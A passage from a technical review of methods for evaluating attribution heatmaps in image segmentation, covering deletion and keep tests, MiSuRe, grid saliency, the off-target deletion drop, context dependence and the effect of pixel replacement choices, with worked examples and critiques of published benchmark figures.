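The disagreement also appears in their averages. They tested nine tools on Pascal VOC with a ResNet-50 classifier and divided each curve by the model's original confidence, so an insertion area can exceed 1. Grad-CAM had the second-best insertion area (1.05) but the second-worst deletion area (0.28). GradientShap, which averages gradients over several altered images, had the best deletion area (0.07) but came sixth on insertion (0.59). Redundant evidence might also help explain why occlusion did best on deletion and worst on insertion in Sakib and colleagues' benchmark.

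Chockler and colleagues conclude that the deletion curve is not a robust measure of an explanation's quality. The starfish example supports this conclusion, but they also have a stake in it, since their method, ReX, came first on insertion and fifth on deletion. Deletion is still useful for testing which parts of an image are necessary for a label, which insertion cannot do. An engineer would need such a test to learn whether a car would lose its label if mud covered one wheel.

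### The masking check in Seg-XRes-CAM

Hasany and colleagues included a small keep test in their 2023 paper on Seg-XRes-CAM. They kept the pixels whose heat was above 0.2, masked the rest of the image and ran the model again. They then recorded the Dice overlap between the new and original predictions within the target region, and the percentage of the image that remained. The percentage is essential because a map that highlights the whole image would get a perfect Dice score.

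They show results for two photographs, explaining one woman in the first and one bird in the second. Each comparison includes Seg-Grad-CAM and several versions of Seg-XRes-CAM. Max pooling gave higher Dice scores than mean pooling, which sometimes failed completely for the bird. But max pooling also kept more of the image, so its higher scores can't establish that it ranks pixels better.

Sakib and colleagues later wrote that the papers on Seg-Grad-CAM and Seg-XRes-CAM both validated their maps by visual comparison rather than by direct intervention. This is slightly too strong for Seg-XRes-CAM, because masking the image and rerunning the model is an intervention, but that test used only two photographs, far too few to rank methods. Because the highlighted pixels were often not sufficient, Hasany and colleagues suggested dilating the highlighted area (expanding its edges outwards).

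### How MiSuRe finds a sufficient region

The same three researchers made dilation part of a new method, MiSuRe, in *MiSuRe is all you need to explain your image segmentation* (2024). The name is short for "minimally sufficient region". The method first grows a region until it is sufficient and then shrinks it:

1. Take the model's predicted mask for the class and set every pixel outside it to zero.
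2. Run the model on this cut-out and compute the Dice score between the new prediction and the original one.
3. If the score is 0.9 or lower, expand the mask by about three pixels on every side and return to step 2.
4. Once the score passes 0.9, record the area as the sufficient region.
5. Shrink the region by adjusting the mask's values in 100 optimisation steps.

The last step minimises

$$\lambda\,\overline{m}+\gamma\,\mathrm{TV}(m)+(1-D)$$

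where $\overline{m}$ is the mean value of the mask, $\mathrm{TV}(m)$ measures how abruptly neighbouring values differ, and $D$ is a weighted Dice score for the class and the background. The first term favours a small mask, the second a smooth one, and the third a preserved prediction. Mask values below 0.2 become zero after each step.

The researchers tested MiSuRe on three image datasets. In the artificial Triangle set, small pictures of clothing lie on a blank background, and the model must segment the three whose centres form a triangle. Synapse contains abdominal CT scans, and COCO contains everyday photographs. The table gives the mean Dice score, followed by the number of pixels kept as a multiple of the object's size. RISE and Seg-Grad-CAM need a heat cutoff.

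| Images and model | MiSuRe | RISE, cutoff 0.2 | RISE, cutoff 0.4 | Seg-Grad-CAM, cutoff 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle, U-Net | 0.965; 0.63 | 0.995; 26 | 0.984; 5.8 | 0.665; 27 |
| Synapse, U-Net | 0.797; 11 | 0.935; 319 | 0.656; 121 | 0.431; 254 |
| Synapse, TransUNet | 0.775; 13 | 0.92; 300 | 0.595; 118 | 0.102; 89 |
| COCO, DeepLabV3 | 0.81; 0.22 | 0.883; 9.2 | 0.639; 3.0 | 0.693; 5.5 |

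On COCO, MiSuRe preserved much of the prediction with about a fifth as many pixels as the object contains. RISE with the lower cutoff scored higher but kept about 40 times as many pixels as MiSuRe, so neither method is clearly better in that comparison. With the higher cutoff, RISE kept more pixels than MiSuRe and still scored lower. The test favours MiSuRe because MiSuRe optimises almost exactly what the test measures, much as a deletion test favours occlusion.

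The final regions often fall short of MiSuRe's own standard. Step 4 guarantees a Dice score above 0.9, but step 5 only balances Dice against region size, and the mean ends up at about 0.8 on Synapse and COCO. In the COCO tuning results, 100 steps at the lowest learning rate are too few to remove any pixels, so the region should be almost the same as in step 4, yet its mean Dice score was only 0.58. Either slightly dimming the pixels lowers Dice sharply, or the two stages compute Dice differently.

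On Synapse and COCO, small objects needed more surrounding pixels relative to their size than large ones did. The researchers conclude that the models need relatively more visual information for small objects. Part of the trend is due to geometry, because adding three pixels on every side makes a 10 by 10 pixel square about 2.6 times as large in area, but a 100 by 100 square only about 1.12 times as large. Small objects also needed more rounds of dilation, which geometry alone doesn't explain.

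### What starting from the predicted mask presupposes

MiSuRe starts from the stated assumption that the most important region includes the object itself, which affects the evidence it can find. The optimisation only removes pixels from the dilated region, so anything farther away can never enter the explanation. If the cut-out alone passes 0.9, the method never tests the surroundings, even if they would have been sufficient too.

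For the model that labels the cyclist by the painted symbol beside her, the cut-out of her body would fail, and the mask would grow until it reached the symbol. Step 5 could then remove the asphalt in between. MiSuRe can therefore find nearby context, but only after including everything at the same distance.

Blacking out every pixel outside the predicted mask also creates an edge along the boundary the model is supposed to draw, so a model could get a high Dice score by labelling whatever isn't black. On COCO and Triangle, MiSuRe's maps mostly highlighted object boundaries, and the researchers infer that the models rely heavily on them. That may be right, but the artificial edge could also contribute to the highlighting. An evaluator could test whether the outline alone is enough for a high Dice score by filling it with flat grey.

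The Triangle images have a related problem. The model's task is to tell the three objects in the triangle from the distractors, but the first cut-out removes the distractors. A model that labels every visible object would then pass, even if it had learned nothing about triangles.

SEAMS, a method by Trędowicz and colleagues, avoids the outline. It adjusts a mask over the whole image for 2,000 steps to keep the model's output close to the original while shrinking the mask's average size. It fills the pixels the mask doesn't keep with a mixture of a blurred and a heavily distorted copy of the same image. The paper tests SEAMS on image classifiers and other image encoders but not on segmentation. The method needs only a differentiable output, so it should also work with the region score.

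SEAMS found different sufficient regions for different networks, even when it preserved their outputs about equally well. Trędowicz and colleagues also note that a region is sufficient only for this mixture of replacements. Another fill might require a larger region. Finding a small region also doesn't mean that it is the only one, as the four regions of the starfish show.

### Six methods on images of buildings

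*A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI in Semantic Segmentation* (Hammoud, Gizzini and Ghandour, 2026) compares six attribution methods on the WHU Building Dataset, a collection of remote-sensing images, using a model that labels pixels as building or background. The removal test masks the pixels above a heat cutoff, and the keep test masks all the others. Hammoud and colleagues tried four cutoffs and based their analysis on 0.4, which they considered a good compromise.

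On the original images, the model correctly labelled 93.58% of building pixels (true positives) and wrongly labelled 1.38% of background pixels as building (false positives). The table shows what changed, with all figures in percentages. The last column is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate in the keep test.

| Method | True positives after removal | True positives after keeping | False positives after keeping | Difference |
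|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 49.05 | 74.79 | 45.82 | 28.97 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 75.12 | 48.98 | 59.18 | −10.20 |
| Ablation-CAM | 85.62 | 51.12 | 67.78 | −16.66 |
| XGrad-CAM | 85.64 | 52.89 | 70.76 | −17.87 |
| Grad-CAM | 85.68 | 54.80 | 72.94 | −18.14 |
| Eigen-CAM | 88.96 | 47.46 | 40.33 | 7.13 |

Removing the pixels that Score-CAM highlighted lowered the true-positive rate by 44.53 percentage points, and keeping only those pixels lowered it by 18.79. Both results are the best among the six methods, and Hammoud and colleagues call Score-CAM the most effective overall.

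The paper doesn't say how many images these results cover. The building and background pixels add up to 262,144, exactly the number in one 512 by 512 image, so the counts could come from a single image or be averages over many.

### Does Score-CAM simply mark more pixels?

With a fixed heat cutoff, two maps that rank the pixels identically can highlight areas of different sizes. For example, squaring every value in a map scaled between 0 and 1 leaves the ranking unchanged, but a pixel with a heat of 0.5 drops to 0.25 and falls below a cutoff of 0.4.

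Highlighting a larger area improves a map's score in both tests. A map that highlights every pixel would lose nothing in the keep test, and removing its pixels would leave no image. It would beat Score-CAM on both measures without identifying which pixels matter. Hammoud and colleagues don't report the highlighted area for any method, so readers can't tell from their tables how much of Score-CAM's lead comes from size.

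The size of the highlighted area seems to affect the results. The paper describes Score-CAM as "highlighting broader regions around the buildings". A third test kept each map's highlighted pixels together with all annotated building pixels, so that only the amount and choice of background differed between methods. Score-CAM still led, with 85.97% true positives compared with 57.72% for Grad-CAM. The background pixels it kept must have helped, either because there were more of them or because they were better chosen.

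Size probably doesn't explain the whole table. If it did, the methods should rank in roughly the same order in both tests, but Grad-CAM++ was second on removal and fifth on keeping. Grad-CAM++ may highlight pixels that are necessary but not sufficient.

Score-CAM may also have an advantage in the keep test because it builds its map from a series of smaller ones. In its original form, it masks the image with each channel's activation pattern, runs the model on what remains, and gives the channel more weight if the class score is high.

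### Reading the score of a mostly masked image

When Hammoud and colleagues kept only the pixels Grad-CAM highlighted, false positives rose from 1.38% to 72.94%. They take this as a sign that Grad-CAM often highlights irrelevant regions. But the masked images were unlike the model's training images, and the model might have classified large masked areas as flat roofs.

The true positives are no easier to interpret. With Grad-CAM's pixels, the model labelled 54.80% of building pixels as building, but also 72.94% of the background. Choosing pixels at random would give equal rates for both, so a method does worse than chance when the background rate is higher, as it is for four of the six methods. Grad-CAM's new prediction no longer separates buildings from background, so it would be misleading to say that its pixels preserved more than half of the original prediction.

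The ranking also changes when the difference is used. Eigen-CAM comes last on true positives in the keep test but second on the difference, because it produces the fewest false positives. A region score computed only over the buildings would miss false positives elsewhere in the output. A keep test in segmentation should therefore compare the whole predicted mask with the original, for example using the Dice score.

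The third test also suggests that masking contributes to the errors. Even with every building pixel visible, the model missed 42% of them when Grad-CAM determined which background pixels were kept. Hammoud and colleagues see this as proof that surrounding pixels are fundamental to the model's predictions, but masking so much of the image could equally explain it. Useful controls would be to run the model on a fully masked image and on one showing only the annotated buildings, with no pixels added from an attribution map. If the model already labelled most of the fully masked image as building, the high false-positive rate would be weak evidence about Grad-CAM.

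The paper's text and table also differ on Score-CAM's precision in the keep test, which is 0.94 in the text and 0.29 in the table. Precision is the share of pixels labelled as building that really are building. The published counts are 39,505 true positives and 95,918 false positives, and 39,505 / (39,505 + 95,918) = 0.29, so the table is right. The text's F1 score of 0.90 is also wrong; the table gives 0.42. The October 2025 preprint, *XAI Evaluation Framework for Semantic Segmentation*, contains the same precision error. Score-CAM still has the highest precision in the table, but more than two thirds of the pixels that the model labelled as building were background.

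### Comparing maps at the same area

In an invented example, a heat cutoff of 0.4 keeps 40% of the image for map A and 10% for map B. To remove the effect of this difference in size, an evaluator can select the same number of pixels from every map and repeat the test with several pixel counts. The table shows the Dice scores for different amounts of the image kept.

| Share of the image kept | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
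|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Map B | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Map B is better than map A in every comparison at equal areas. With the heat cutoff, A seems much better, scoring 0.70 to B's 0.45.

De Marinis and colleagues use this approach for few-shot segmentation. They keep the top 1% or 5% of pixels in the annotated example images, set the rest to zero and measure how many points of mean IoU the model loses on a new image. The losses below are for DCAMA, one of the matching models, with a single example image from Pascal VOC.

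| Pixels chosen by | Loss with 1% kept | Loss with 5% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Affinity Explainer | 20.2 | 6.8 |
| Noisy copy of the annotated mask | 33.6 | 16.0 |
| Random choice | 48.7 | 34.6 |

All three rankings keep the same number of pixels, so size can't explain Affinity Explainer's lead. For each area, the test takes two model runs per map, including one on the unaltered examples. A full curve takes 75 runs in their set-up.

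Testing with only one size of kept area may not be enough, because the gap between two methods can depend on that size. When another model, SANSA, was given five example images and only 1% of the pixels were kept, Affinity Explainer lost 16.2 points and XRAI, a gradient method that scores whole regions, lost 23.0. At 5%, the losses were nearly equal, at 3.8 and 3.9.

Keeping more pixels does not always help, either. DMTNet with five examples lost 33.9 points when a random 1% of pixels were kept and 46.0 points when a random 5% were kept. Scattered pixels on a black background may confuse the model more than an almost empty image does. Matching the area therefore doesn't remove the effect of shape, so the random control should use compact patches here too.

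Chockler and colleagues instead add pixels in the order each map ranks them until the classifier returns its original label, then compare how much of the image each map needed. On Pascal VOC with ResNet-50, ReX needed 4% of the image on average, Grad-CAM 8% and GradientShap 39%. With a vision transformer, ReX needed 22%, so these areas can be compared only within one model. A segmentation version could report the smallest area at which the Dice score reaches 0.9.

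In segmentation, the evaluator also has to decide whether to set the kept area as a share of the image or of the target region. Five percent of a 224 by 224 image is about 2,500 pixels, which is two and a half times the size of a 1,000-pixel object but only a quarter of the size of a 10,000-pixel one. Setting the area as a multiple of the target region's size, such as 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 2, keeps it proportional for small and large objects.

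## Evidence outside the target region

TDD replaces only pixels inside $M$, so evaluators need another way to test context such as the cyclist's bicycle. Hoyer and colleagues explain a model's predictions by searching for the context it uses. Sakib and colleagues also measure the effect of pixels outside $M$, but they count a large effect against the attribution map.

### Grid saliency

Hoyer and colleagues start with an image that shows only the target object, with everything else painted in one flat colour. Their method, grid saliency, looks for the smallest part of the surroundings that restores the original prediction inside the object. A mask $m$ sets how visible the context is at each location, from 0 (painted over) to 1 (fully visible), and the method minimises

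$$\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1+\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\max\big(p_{c,i}(x)-p_{c,i}(x_m),\,0\big)$$

where $x_m$ is the image with the object and the selected context visible. The first term adds up the mask's values, so every visible patch of context has a cost, which $\lambda$ sets. The second term is the average loss of probability inside the target region. A pixel whose probability rises above its original value counts as zero, so it cannot make up for losses at other pixels.

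The table applies this to model B from the street scene, which uses the painted symbol to label the cyclist. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.05, the symbol and the bicycle each fill one cell of the mask, and nothing else in the surroundings matters. No pixel's probability rises above its original value.

| Visible context | Region score | Cost of the mask | Lost probability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
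| None | 0.22 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Bicycle | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Symbol | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

The mask that shows only the symbol has the lowest total. Adding the bicycle would recover the last 0.02 of the score but add a penalty of 0.05. If a model needed no context, the empty mask would have a total of zero and the map would be blank.

MiSuRe has to expand the object's outline until it reaches the relevant context, whereas grid saliency can select a distant patch directly. Grid saliency is still a form of keep test, so it finds one sufficient piece of context even if others would have worked equally well. It also shows only context that supports the label. Painting over a patch that counts against the label raises the label's probability, so the method leaves that patch hidden.

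### Digits on textured backgrounds

A model has a context bias if it relies on a link between an object and its surroundings that happens to hold in the training data. Hoyer and colleagues planted such a link to test whether attribution maps would reveal it. They generated grey images of 64 by 64 pixels, each with a handwritten digit from MNIST. One texture filled the digit, and two others filled the upper and lower halves of the background. A U-Net had to segment and identify the digit.

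In the unbiased images, every texture was equally likely to appear with every digit. In the biased images, one digit always appeared with one background texture, placed at random in the upper or lower half. That texture never appeared with any other digit when the bias was strong, but sometimes did when it was weak. The researchers paired each of the ten digits with five textures in turn.

A network could ignore the texture and still recognise the digit by its shape, so the researchers first checked whether the networks had learned to associate the two. They took the networks trained on biased images and tested them on unbiased ones. The IoU for the tied digit dropped clearly, and dropped further after training with the strong bias. The IoU also dropped for similar-looking digits. For example, tying the nine to a texture lowered the IoU for the four, most likely because the network associated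 the texture with the nine.

Hoyer and colleagues then compared grid saliency with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which averages gradients over copies of the image ranging from nearly black to full brightness. They scored each map on detection and localisation. Detection is the average heat over the background, which should be high for the tied digit and low for the others. Localisation is the share of the background heat that lies in the half with the tied texture, so a map with evenly spread heat scores about 0.5.

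All three gradient methods scored about 0.5 on localisation, while grid saliency scored above 0.9 with both the strong and the weak bias. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad also failed to detect the bias reliably. Their results depended heavily on which texture the researchers tied to the digit, and for some textures most of the attribution was in the wrong half.

Integrated gradients detected the bias about as well as grid saliency, but it also put a lot of heat on the background of unbiased digits. Separating biased from unbiased digits would therefore require a threshold, which Hoyer and colleagues point out would be especially hard to set when the bias is weak. Some of the extra heat could be justified, because a network needs the background next to a digit to find its edge, even if the texture doesn't help identify the digit. But integrated gradients also placed the heat for digits tied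 to a texture only slightly better than chance, so the need to find edges can't fully explain the extra heat.

The comparison is fair in one important respect, because the researchers averaged the gradient maps over the same 4 by 4 grid that grid saliency used. Grid saliency gave similar results with two other network backbones and over a broad range of settings. However, the planted cue filled half the background, making it easy to find with a coarse mask. A cue the size of the painted symbol would be a harder test.

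### Riders, pedestrians and a cow

Hoyer and colleagues also applied grid saliency to Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs, using DeepLabV3+ with a MobileNetV2 backbone. They optimised a mask of 16 by 32 cells for each prediction and added up the heat on each class of object in the surroundings. For riders, much more of the heat fell on bicycles than the riders' immediate surroundings would suggest, and less fell on roads, vegetation and buildings.

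They also separated correct predictions from errors. The table shows how much of the context heat fell on bicycles and buildings.

| Annotated class | Predicted class | Heat on bicycles | Heat on buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rider | Rider | 22% | 11% |
| Rider | Person | 10% | 24% |
| Person | Person | 3% | 22% |
| Person | Rider | 18% | 13% |

Riders mistaken for pedestrians had less heat on bicycles than correctly labelled riders did, and pedestrians mistaken for riders had six times as much heat there as correctly labelled pedestrians. This is consistent with the network using a nearby bicycle to decide between the two classes.

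The pattern could partly reflect which objects were visible in the photographs. If a parked car hides a rider's bicycle, there cannot be much heat on the bicycle in the map, and the rider may also be harder to recognise for other reasons. The table of errors does not include a baseline for how much of the bicycle was visible in each group. A more direct test would be to paint over the bicycles beside correctly labelled riders and count how many of those riders the model then labels as pedestrians.

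The percentages also don't show how often the network needs context. Hoyer and colleagues left out images in which the mask ended up empty, which happens when an object needs no context. They also left out images in which the final mask failed to restore about 90% of the original probability. These exclusions and a minimum object size left 39 of the 500 images for the main analysis of riders. In those images, the maps show where sufficient context lay, but the researchers note that the masks usually contained more context than necessary.

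In the clearest example, a network labelled a cow in a COCO photograph as a horse. Grid saliency highlighted the context behind this mistake, and when the researchers removed that context, the network labelled the animal correctly. They attribute the mistake to a bias in the training data, in which horses are more likely than cows to appear on roads. The experiment shows that context caused this error, but testing their explanation would require counting the cows and horses on roads in the training images.

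If a model relies on the surroundings to predict the label "horse", a faithful map should put heat there. Most viewers would think the map was wrong, because they would expect it to highlight the animal's head or legs. The map would also score poorly in the pointing game and on the share of heat inside the object, even though it shows what the engineer has to fix.

### The off-target deletion drop

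Sakib and colleagues measure evidence outside the target region with the off-target deletion drop (ODD). It works like TDD, but the evaluator ranks only the pixels outside $M$ and replaces the top 20% of those:

$$\text{ODD}=\frac{s_c(x,M)-s_c(x'',M)}{s_c(x,M)},\qquad \text{leakage ratio}=\frac{|\text{ODD}|}{|\text{TDD}|}$$

Here $x''$ is the image with the outside pixels replaced. Sakib and colleagues treat a large absolute ODD as a sign of "undesired sensitivity" to pixels outside the target, and a lower value is better in their results.

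Gradient maps can highlight irrelevant objects, such as a second bicycle parked across the road, which is a legitimate worry. ODD is meant to detect this fault but misses it, because replacing that bicycle would leave the region score unchanged and give an ODD of zero, the best possible result.

The two models from the street scene show what ODD rewards instead. Suppose each map ranks one object highest outside the cyclist's body and fills the rest of the top 20% with pixels that have no effect. Replacing the bicycle lowers model A's score from 0.80 to 0.30, and replacing the symbol lowers model B's from 0.80 to 0.25. The parked van affects neither model's score.

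| Object ranked highest outside $M$ | ODD for model A | ODD for model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| Painted symbol | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| Parked van | 0 | 0 |

For each model, the map that correctly identifies the context gets the worst ODD, and the map that highlights the van gets the best. Every map in a column explains the same model, so choosing the map with the lowest ODD means choosing the one that shows the least about how that model uses context. A high ODD may well be undesirable in the model itself, since an engineer would want model B to stop relying on road markings.

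ODD does not measure how much of a map's heat falls on the surroundings either. It uses only the ranking of the outside pixels, so dividing all their values by 1,000 would leave it unchanged. Two maps can have the same ODD even if one has 99% of its heat on the cyclist and the other has 99% on the van.

The leakage ratio can also be high for a small object just because the evaluator replaces far more pixels outside the object than inside it. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, if the object covers 1,000 pixels, TDD replaces 200 of them, while ODD replaces 9,835 pixels outside the object, about 49 times as many. If the object covers 10,000 pixels, ODD replaces only about four times as many pixels as TDD.

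### Averages above 1

The absolute value in the leakage ratio also combines two opposite results. ODD is positive when the highest-ranked outside pixels supported the prediction, and negative when replacing them raised the region score, which means that on balance they counted against the class. If the map is supposed to show supporting evidence, a negative ODD suggests the map is wrong and a positive one suggests it may be right, but Sakib and colleagues penalise both.

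On Pascal VOC, the average absolute ODD for the elementwise gradient map was 0.982, with a standard deviation of 1.228. The two runs with DeepLabV3 had averages of about 2.565, compared with about 0.265 for FCN and 0.116 for LRASPP. ODD, like TDD, can never exceed 1, so the DeepLabV3 results must include some large negative values. An ODD below −1 means that covering the background more than doubled the region score.

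For the average to be 2.565, at least one image must have an ODD of −2.565 or lower. The region score in that image rose to at least 3.565 times its original value. Since the score cannot exceed 1, it must have started at 0.28 or less, so the network had given the annotated class a low probability.

A few such images could account for the whole result. Suppose 99 of 100 images have an absolute ODD of 0.10. In the last one, the network almost misses the object, and covering the background raises the region score from 0.002 to 0.50. Its ODD is −249, which brings the average absolute ODD over all 100 images to 2.59.

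Sakib and colleagues attribute the high value to an effect specific to the DeepLabV3 backbone, because it appeared with both random seeds. However, the two seeds are almost the same measurement. Counting each of the three network averages twice reproduces the reported mean and standard deviation, so the second seed must have given nearly the same average as the first. Both runs also used the same weights, so a few missed objects could have dominated both.

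The cow example shows how such values can arise. If an evaluator chose "cow" as the class and the annotated animal as $M$, the region score would start low and rise once the context was removed. An increase from 0.05 to 0.60 gives an ODD of −11. The network does depend on context here, but the road is evidence against "cow", so a map of supporting evidence should not rank it highly.

### Why occlusion scored lowest

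Occlusion had the lowest average absolute ODD in the benchmark. This is surprising because Occlusion measures the effect of covering each cell, including cells outside the object, so it should find context well and therefore score badly on ODD.

One likely reason is that occlusion avoids negative values by ranking cells according to how much covering them lowers the region score. Cells that raise the score when covered rank at the bottom, so the top 20% of outside pixels seldom include them. A gradient map can rank such pixels highly, because a small change to a pixel can have the opposite effect on the score from removing it. The large average for the elementwise gradient map with DeepLabV3 must come from increases in the score when pixels are removed.

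Occlusion may also have missed redundant context. If either wheel of the cyclist's bicycle is enough for her label, both may rank below cells with slight random effects. Replacing the top 20% might then leave one wheel intact. The low ODD would then reflect a fault in the map, though the benchmark counts it as a strength.

The fixed grid may contribute as well. At the edge of the cyclist's body, road pixels may rank highly outside $M$ only because they share a cell with part of her jacket. ODD replaces only the road pixels, which may have little effect. In this case occlusion does credit the wrong pixels, and that error also improves its ODD score.

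The averages can't show which of these explanations matters most. The per-image results that Sakib and colleagues released would help, because the first explanation predicts many more negative ODDs for gradient maps than for occlusion. If most values were positive for all methods, missed context or cells at the object's edge would be more likely explanations.

### Measuring how far a model depends on context

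An evaluator can measure how much a model depends on context without using an attribution map, by replacing everything outside $M$ and dividing the fall in the region score by the original score. For model B, the score falls from 0.80 to 0.22, a context dependence of 0.73. This number describes the model's behaviour on one image, so it is the same for every attribution map, and whether a map shows that dependence is a separate question.

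The evaluator should leave a narrow strip of background around the object. Without it, the test would also measure whether the model needs a natural edge to find the object's outline.

Shetty and colleagues instead measure dependence on particular objects, by counting how often erasing an object changes the IoU of another class by more than a set amount. The results link the segmentation of sidewalks to cars, for example, which makes them easier to act on than a single number for the whole background. However, they erase only objects that cover less than 30% of the image, because their software fills larger gaps poorly, and they exclude classes such as road and sky. So their method can't show whether a model needs the road to recognise a car.

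They also report that the segmentation network UperNet scored 0.67 on sidewalks in 258 images with cars, but only 0.40 in 149 images without cars. That comparison is weak evidence on its own, because streets without cars may differ in many other ways. Erasing the cars from the same photographs removes most of those differences.

In one example, erasing a car led the network to label part of the road as sidewalk. A region score computed over the real sidewalk would miss this error because the mislabeled pixels lie outside it. Evaluators should therefore also compare the predicted masks before and after the change, leaving out the pixels they replaced.

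Recent studies of related tasks suggest that dependence on context is common. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) tested image classifiers and found that removing the natural background lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 percentage points. With only the background visible, some classifiers still ranked the right class in their top five for up to about 40% of images. Context can therefore be quite informative even when the object alone is usually enough. An evaluator who only removes the context will underestimate how much information it contains.

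*Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) tested object retrieval, the task of finding other images of the same object. ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, kept only 66% of its accuracy when given nothing but the object. The paper attributes this to the network's wide receptive field, which means that in the deeper layers, features at the object's location already contain information from its surroundings.

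The same mixing can occur in a segmentation network, so the painted symbol may appear dark in a map from a deep layer even when the model relies on it. The evaluator therefore has to change the image to measure how much the model relies on the symbol.

*Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets* (2026) uses "context" for the mean and standard deviation of each channel inside the network, rather than for surrounding pixels. These statistics carry information about where the scan was made. Replacing them with those of another scan tests a dependence that affects the whole image. No heatmap could assign this dependence to a particular region, and ODD does not measure it.

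### Checking the credit given to context

The second question is whether the attribution a map assigns to pixels outside $M$ matches how much the model depends on them. ODD can help answer it if the evaluator keeps the sign, treats a higher value as better and subtracts the result for random patches of the same total area.

For model B, random patches that cover 20% of the background would hit the symbol about one time in five. The score would drop by about 0.11 on average, which gives an ODD of 0.14. The table compares three maps, assuming that ties are broken at random when a map has no heat outside the cyclist's body.

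| Map for model B | Heat outside $M$ | ODD | ODD minus random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on the symbol | 90% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Only on her body | 0% | 0.14 | 0 |
| Mostly on the parked van | 90% | 0 | −0.14 |

The rule of Sakib and colleagues would rank the map of the van best of the three and the map of the symbol worst. Subtracting the random result and preferring higher values reverses the order. The evaluator also needs the share of heat outside $M$ to distinguish a map that highlights the wrong context from one that highlights no context.

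If a model ignores context, every map will have an ODD of about zero. Any heat outside $M$ is then misplaced, and the best map has the least of it. The same 90% can therefore be right for one model and wrong for another. The share of heat outside $M$ need not equal the measured dependence on context, because maps have arbitrary scales and evidence can be redundant. Across many images, though, a faithful method should put more heat outside $M$ where the model depends more on context.

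A check of this kind already exists for concepts, the patterns that individual channels of a network respond to. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) propose L-CRP in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the units that contributed to it. They let the score pass through only one channel of a chosen layer at a time, which produces a separate heatmap for each concept. In one image of a horse jumping a hurdle, the heatmap for a vertical-bar concept highlighted the hurdle. An ordinary heatmap would not have separated this evidence from the rest.

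For each concept, they compute a context score, which is the share of the concept's positive heat that lies outside the annotated object, averaged over several images. They then alter the background with noise or flat colours and measure how much the concept's relevance changes. If the context scores are right, relevance should change more for concepts with more heat in the background.

L-CRP's context scores predicted sensitivity to the background moderately well in the two segmentation models, with correlations of 0.55 for a U-Net on Cityscapes and 0.68 for DeepLabV3+ on Pascal VOC. Scores based only on how active a channel was, regardless of whether that activity affected the prediction, had correlations of 0.50 and 0.63, so L-CRP improved the ranking only slightly. It improved accuracy more. Across all four models in the study, two of them object detectors, context scores typically differed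 from sensitivity by 0.17 for L-CRP and 0.40 for channel activity, which overestimated the use of context.

Dreyer and colleagues measure sensitivity by the change in a concept's relevance. They compute that relevance with the same propagation method as the heatmap, so a high correlation could partly reflect a shared error. They test one of the object detectors, YOLOv6, more independently. Its frisbee detections relied on concepts for dogs, and when they removed the dog from a photograph and filled the gap, the detector missed the frisbee. Switching off the dog concepts lowered the frisbee score by about 6% in images with a dog and had no significant effect in images without one.

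The same two steps would work for segmentation with the region score as the outcome. An evaluator could rank the objects around the cyclist by their heat, replace them one at a time, and check whether replacing the highest-ranked objects lowers the score most. *ContextShift* (2026), a benchmark for object detection, changes the surroundings while keeping the object unchanged. That precaution matters here too, because replacing the bicycle could also remove the cyclist's foot on the pedal.

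## How the replacement of removed pixels changes the result

Deletion and keep tests have to replace the removed pixels with something, because most networks require a value at every pixel. The altered image is unlike the training images. If the region score falls after an evaluator paints a grey patch over the cyclist's jacket, the cause may be the loss of the jacket or the patch itself.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, show that image classifiers can react strongly to the patch. They blacked out 16-by-16-pixel squares in a photograph of a flatworm, and the network ResNet-50 changed its label to crossword puzzle, jigsaw puzzle or cliff dwelling. It mislabelled the image whether they removed the most important squares, the least important ones or a random selection. Across many photographs, its wrong labels were largely unrelated to the image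 once a quarter of it was black.

They also ran a deletion test on ResNet-50 with four LIME maps: its own, one from a copy trained with a different random seed, one from a transformer, and a random one. Deleting pixels according to each map changed the network's labels at about the same rate, so the test could not distinguish the network's own map from a random one. The false positives on mostly masked images of buildings may have a similar cause.

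### What each replacement removes and adds

| Replacement | What it removes | What it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black | colour and texture | leaves dark objects almost unchanged, adds sharp edges |
| Mean colour | colour and texture | leaves grey surfaces almost unchanged, adds a flat patch |
| Blur | fine texture and small shapes | leaves average colours and large shapes |
| Random noise | colour and texture | adds a strong texture of its own |
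| Estimate from neighbouring pixels | detail inside the hole | continues the colours around the hole |
| Generated content | the original object or surface | adds realistic new detail |

Setting removed pixels to zero in the raw image makes them black. But many networks first subtract the mean colour from every pixel, and setting pixels to zero after that step replaces them with the mean colour.

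The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that replacing pixels with a fixed value does not necessarily remove information. Asphalt, for example, is already close to grey, so painting over it with the mean colour might barely change the score, even if the model depends on the asphalt.

Blur leaves even more behind. A blurred road is still a wide grey band at the bottom of the image, and a segmentation model may still label it correctly. *FRInGe* (2026), which evaluates maps for image classifiers, corrects for this by measuring how much of the score survives when the whole image is blurred:

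$$\tilde{s}=\frac{s-s_{\text{blur}}}{s_{\text{orig}}-s_{\text{blur}}}$$

Here $s$ is the score of the partly blurred image, and the result is clipped to between 0 and 1. If the original image scores 0.80 and the fully blurred image scores 0.30, a score of 0.55 becomes 0.5 because 0.55 is halfway between the two. The correction makes images easier to compare, but it can't show whether the model uses the colours and large shapes that blur preserves.

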